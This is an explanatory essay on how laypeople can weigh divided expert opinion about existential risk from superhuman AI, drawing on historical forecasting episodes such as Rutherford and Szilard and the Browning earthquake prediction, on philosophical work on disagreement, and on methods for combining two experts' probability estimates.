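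Physicists in 1939 also disagreed about what counts as a remote risk. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, tells how Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the atomic bomb. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that a 10 per cent chance of dying was not remote. Laypeople who defer to an expert's "I'm not worried" may therefore be adopting a mood that the expert's own estimate doesn't justify.

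### When laypeople should defer

Deferring to experts is usually sensible. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will often hold less rational beliefs than people who trust specialists.

Proponents reply that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who endorses it. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) puts this as "argument screens off evidence from authority". We can infer from an expert's opinion that good reasons probably exist, but once we have the reasons, we can judge them directly. MIRI imagines two people who both look vaguely like cranks, one predicting that UFOs will land in Greenland within a century and the other predicting AGI. If only the second has good arguments, their initial appearance hardly matters.

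This is right for anyone who can judge the arguments reliably, but outsiders often can't, so authority still counts for them after they have heard the argument. Suppose that one in ten of the surprising arguments you meet is sound, and that you accept 90 per cent of the sound ones but also 40 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, you will accept 9 that are sound and 36 that are not. An argument that convinces you therefore has only a 20 per cent chance of being sound, up from 10 per cent before you heard it. If a specialist who accepts 95 per cent of sound arguments and 5 per cent of unsound ones independently endorses it too, the chance rises to about 83 per cent.

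Scott Alexander, now a prominent proponent, described the problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read a rebuttal and found that obviously correct, and the same happened with the reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field are often wise to ignore the arguments and keep the conventional view.

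The number of arguments for AI risk is not a reason to trust them either. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sets out several distinct arguments and treats their variety as weak evidence against their quality, since weak arguments are easy to come up with and one strong argument would be enough.

All this is a good reason not to become 95 per cent certain of doom after reading one persuasive book, but it supports confidence in safety only if the experts have a settled view to defer to. When they don't, a layperson has to choose between them. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that can help.

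| What a layperson can check | How it stands with superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| How well each side answers the other | Each has good answers to some objections and weak answers to others |
| How many other experts agree | Researchers are divided, and many have not studied the argument |
| Qualifications | Both sides include some of the most eminent people in the field |
| Interests and biases | Both sides have money and reputations at stake |
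| Past record | Doubters have often underestimated AI and proponents have set dates too early, but nobody has a record on existential catastrophes |

Goldman also warned against relying only on the number of experts who hold a view. If eleven experts each have a 70 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If ten of them merely repeat what the eleventh says, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time. A thousand AI researchers who have absorbed the field's usual attitude without examining the question therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand separate investigations, and so do a thousand proponents who have all read Bostrom.

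### Which experts

Yampolskiy answers the argument from authority by saying that most AI researchers are the wrong experts. He points out that someone who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits, though a building needs both.

Research on intuition gives reason to doubt expert predictions about superhuman AI. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts develop trustworthy intuitions when their field has stable patterns and gives them plenty of prompt feedback. Chess players get both, while people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts get neither. AI researchers soon learn whether a new training method raised a test score, but they have had no feedback on predictions about how a superhuman system behaves, because no such system exists.

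In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio admits that before ChatGPT came out, he and most of his colleagues thought such abilities were decades away. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he adds that he already knew some of the arguments about AI safety but took them seriously only when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. A sceptic can call this an emotional conversion, and love for a grandchild is indeed no evidence about AI. But his earlier lack of concern didn't rest on a refutation of the arguments either, and the same may be true of other researchers who are unconcerned.

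Relying on AI safety researchers instead of AI researchers in general doesn't solve the problem, because people seldom devote their careers to a danger they consider imaginary. Philosophy of religion has a similar selection effect. About seven in ten philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with fewer than one in five philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments better, but many believed in God before they specialised.

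A better approach is to ask different people about different premises. Machine-learning researchers are probably the best judges of what the next few generations of AI will be able to do. Political scientists, economists and computer security specialists can help judge whether institutions could contain a hostile system. Nobody is a proven expert on what goals a superhuman system would have, though researchers who study the goals of current models come closest.

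### Rutherford and Szilard

Proponents often cite Ernest Rutherford to show that even a leading expert can be wrong about what is coming. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in England that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". A 2025 UnHerd essay repeats the usual sequel, in which Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

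Jardine explains in *A Point of View* that Szilard gave two accounts of how he got the idea. In one, he read the report of Rutherford's speech in *The Times* on 12 September and had the idea at once. In the other, he worried about the speech for weeks before the answer came to him in early October, as he waited to cross a London street. Jardine finds the later date more plausible. In both accounts, Rutherford's remark provoked the idea that refuted it, so the timing was not a coincidence.

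Rutherford also had a good point. *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was discussing experiments that fired a beam of protons at atoms. So few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released, and nobody has ever made a useful power source that way. He may not have believed the broader claim. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy and played down the prospect because he dreaded a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise says he feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace.

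Szilard's idea was incomplete because he didn't know of an element that gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one. His 1934 patent proposed reactions with beryllium that would not have worked, and a physicist could reasonably have dismissed it that year. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, notes that the idea came five years before the discovery of nuclear fission, nine before the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve before the bomb.

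Rutherford was right about the method he was considering, but newspapers reported him as ruling out every method. *Technology Forecasting* describes this as a common error among pessimists about technology, who find a flaw in one method and forget that an invention needs only one method that works. Some sceptics make the same error when they argue that superhuman AI is impossible because today's language models have faults.

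The examples do not show that experts usually make this mistake. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) examines those used by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, and finds them weaker than they look. Wilbur Wright supposedly said in 1901, two years before he flew, that people would not fly for fifty years. But the only evidence is his own recollection in 1908, and the remark may have been an outburst of frustration. Fermi's 10 per cent may have been a sound estimate, even though the event then happened. Most importantly, anyone who looks for failed predictions will find a few, whether experts are right 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Stuart Russell uses some of the same examples, but repeating them adds little evidence.

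One reader replied to Aird that Fermi's exact percentage hardly matters, because one of the world's best physicists lacked the information to tell that a chain reaction was possible four years before he oversaw the first one. That is a fair reading, and it supports the modest claim that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible.

### An alarm that experts were right to dismiss

Rutherford's case should be considered alongside that of Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology. Browning announced a 50 per cent chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990, reasoning that tidal forces on the Earth's crust would then be unusually strong. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reports that nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction,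 but much of the public believed it. Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million for extra earthquake insurance. On the day, school closures led to up to 40,000 absences, and about thirty broadcasting vans waited in the small town.

Nothing happened. One quiet day can't refute a 50 per cent forecast, but Browning had also been almost certain that a major earthquake would strike somewhere in the same broad band of latitudes. No earthquake of even magnitude 6 struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

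Almost any alarm can attract one qualified supporter. People who wanted to believe Browning could point to David Stewart, of a university centre for earthquake studies, who called Browning perhaps the most intelligent person he had ever met. An advertisement for Browning's videotapes quoted the remark. Physics World reported that Walter Wagner, a trained nuclear physicist, had gone to court in Hawaii to stop the large particle collider at CERN from starting up.

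The seismologists and the physicists who defended the collider deserved more trust than Rutherford because they had evidence directly relevant to the alarm. Seismologists could compare long records of tides and earthquakes, and physicists could point to the harmless collisions of cosmic rays. Both groups were also nearly unanimous. AI researchers who dismiss the danger have no comparable record, and their field is far from unanimous.

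The seismologists rejected Browning's date and his method without claiming that New Madrid was safe. A series of great earthquakes struck the area in 1811 and 1812, and the fault remains dangerous. A layperson can likewise reject a prophecy about AI that comes with a specific date and still think the underlying risk is real.

### Waiting until everyone agrees

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues against waiting until most experts are worried about AI before starting to worry, because that agreement will come too late, if it comes at all.

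The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. If students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reacted in about 98 per cent of groups. But five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were alarmed, and saw only calm faces. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

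He expects no such signal for AGI, for two main reasons. The people closest to success know things that the rest of the field doesn't, so the average researcher will be among the last to see it coming. Researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. By the time researchers can see how to build AGI with the tools they have, somebody will have almost finished building it.

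Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs scored between 50 and 60 per cent at the time, and reached about 90 per cent in 2019, around the end of the two years. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but the question is worth asking anyone who is confident about the next thirty years.

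The essay wrongly predicted that the heads of major AI groups would keep mocking the fear of catastrophe until the end. Several of them have publicly warned of extinction since 2023. But the essay was right that such warnings would not produce agreement.

If experts would disagree both when AGI was two years away and when it was fifty years away, we can't infer from their disagreement how close it is. Yudkowsky accepts this, and claims only that waiting for agreement is a bad plan. But cranks also predict that the authorities will see the truth too late, so we can't use the argument to distinguish a neglected danger from an imaginary one.

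Governments can also act before experts agree. They signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in September 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. But satellites and ground stations had already measured that hole, which made it much harder to ignore than a prediction.

### Disagreement as a reason for caution

The UnHerd essay argues that when experts disagree about whether a technology could destroy the world, a layperson should be uncertain, and that this uncertainty should be somewhat frightening. Its example is atomic energy in the early 1930s. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer in the study of radioactivity, had been saying for more than twenty years that atoms might release enormous power, but Rutherford, his former collaborator, called the idea moonshine. An educated layperson could side with either man but had no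 means of telling who was right. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, where Hinton and Bengio fear extinction and LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

Bengio reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Because the stakes are high and nobody can yet show how to make a superhuman system behave as its developers intend, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks the usual reassurances fall far short of that. He uses expert polls only as support. He would trust the 5 per cent median about as much as economists' combined long-term predictions, as an important signal that cannot drive policy alone.

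Bengio is right about where the burden of proof lies if the question is whether to investigate the danger, but the burden is less one-sided when a precaution has serious drawbacks or dangers of its own. Wagner's lawsuit against the collider shows that disagreement alone proves little. Disagreement supports caution more strongly when the worried experts are numerous, well informed and able to give reasons. On all three counts, the case for caution about AI is far stronger than the case against the collider was.

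Philosophers have debated what the experts themselves should do when they disagree. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives an example in which you and a friend, equally good at arithmetic, each work out your share of a restaurant bill. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in your answer, since you have no independent reason to think your friend made the mistake. Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence matters as well as the two opinions. If you did the sum correctly, the figures on the bill still support your answer, and you need not give your friend's wrong answer equal weight.

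Applied to AI, Christensen's view would require both LeCun and Hinton to move a long way towards the middle. Adam Elga also defends giving equal weight to the views of equals, but his *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) offers a reason they could give for not moving. On complex subjects such as the morality of abortion, people who disagree about the main question usually disagree about many related ones too, so neither regards the other as equally reliable to begin with. This describes the AI dispute accurately, and it may help to explain why months of debate hardly moved the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But both sides can give this reason, so it can't show which is right, and laypeople who have no developed views of their own can't give it.

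### Combining 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent

Imagine a layperson who trusts two experts equally. One puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. The plain average is about 10 per cent. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds:

O = √(O₁ × O₂), and p = O / (1 + O)

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the first expert they are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and for the second about 0.001. The square root of their product is about 0.016, which gives a probability of about 1.6 per cent. So two respectable methods applied to the same two opinions give results that differ by a factor of more than six.

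Changing the second expert's estimate makes the reason clear:

| First expert | Second expert | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

The plain average is almost the same whether the second expert says one in a hundred or one in a million. It suits a layperson who thinks one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities, but a single overconfident sceptic can pull it almost to zero. If one expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say.

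The geometric mean has one technical advantage over the plain average. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by ten, it gives the same answer whether we combine their estimates before or after the news. Methods based on odds have also done well in tests on political forecasts. But those tests used many forecasters and questions that soon had answers, so they don't show which method is better for two people's guesses about extinction.

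Whether we put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or 1.6 per cent matters for some decisions. Suppose a treaty would remove a tenth of that risk but add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of some other permanent catastrophe, perhaps by delaying defences against pandemics. At 10 per cent, the treaty would remove 1 percentage point and be worth having, but at 1.6 per cent it would remove only 0.16 points and raise the overall risk. A programme of outside testing that removed the same tenth without adding any danger would be worth a great deal of money on either estimate. Even 1.6 per cent is slightly higher than the proportion of space shuttle flights that ended in the loss of the shuttle, and few people would accept that risk for all of humanity.

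Asking the experts for their reasons is more useful than either formula. The first expert may think that superhuman AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and would then carry a 25 per cent risk. The second may put its chance of arriving at 1 per cent and the risk after that at 10 per cent. Their overall risk estimates are therefore 20 and 0.1 per cent, and nearly all of the disagreement is about timing. If superhuman AI did arrive, either formula would combine their estimates of 25 and 10 per cent into a risk of 16 to 18 per cent. A layperson who learned this would look for evidence about timing instead of averaging the overall estimates.

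### Citing experts when it suits

Neither side treats expert opinion consistently. MIRI explains why arguments matter more than appearances, then immediately adds that the appearances look good anyway and lists ten prominent researchers, including Russell and Hinton. This is fair, since it offers the list only to readers who insist on judging by appearances, but the list leaves out the researchers who disagree.

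Critics have a stronger case against Yampolskiy, who appeals in his survey to a consensus on AI risk but denies that votes decide what is true. As evidence of the consensus, he cites open letters with thousands of signatures. He also passes on Seth Baum's advice to correct misinformation by building expert consensus and the public's perception of it. But when Dubhashi and Lappin claim that the majority is on the other side, he answers that 2 + 2 would not be 5 even if every mathematician believed it.

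The best defence is that Yampolskiy trusts only specialists in AI safety, which would make the appeal to consensus consistent with the remark about cement. But he rejects the authority of specialists too in the line about mathematicians, and in one passage the survey attributes the consensus to "the AI Safety community", whose members mostly joined because they were worried. He should have said that expert opinion is evidence but not proof, and that researchers are divided.

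Sceptics are just as inconsistent when they cite the quiet majority but dismiss Hinton and Bengio as old men who have lost their judgement. Ng was fairer. In the letter where he cites the majority, he also wrote that he respected some of the people who feared extinction too much to dismiss them, and he arranged to hear their reasons.

### What expert opinion can establish

Surveys and signed statements do answer the charge that only cranks fear superhuman AI. Cranks reject an expert consensus, and there is no consensus on this question. Many of the field's most cited researchers consider the danger serious, as do many people with no stake in the AI companies. Respectable people therefore disagree about whether the risk is serious or small.

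Expert opinion is evidence against certainty on either side. MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do nothing, and sceptics who call the danger impossible both need arguments strong enough to outweigh the judgement of most people who have studied AI. But expert opinion can't settle whether a superhuman system would seek power or whether people could stop it, because the experts have no special way of knowing. Nor can it provide a probability precise enough for choosing between expensive policies.
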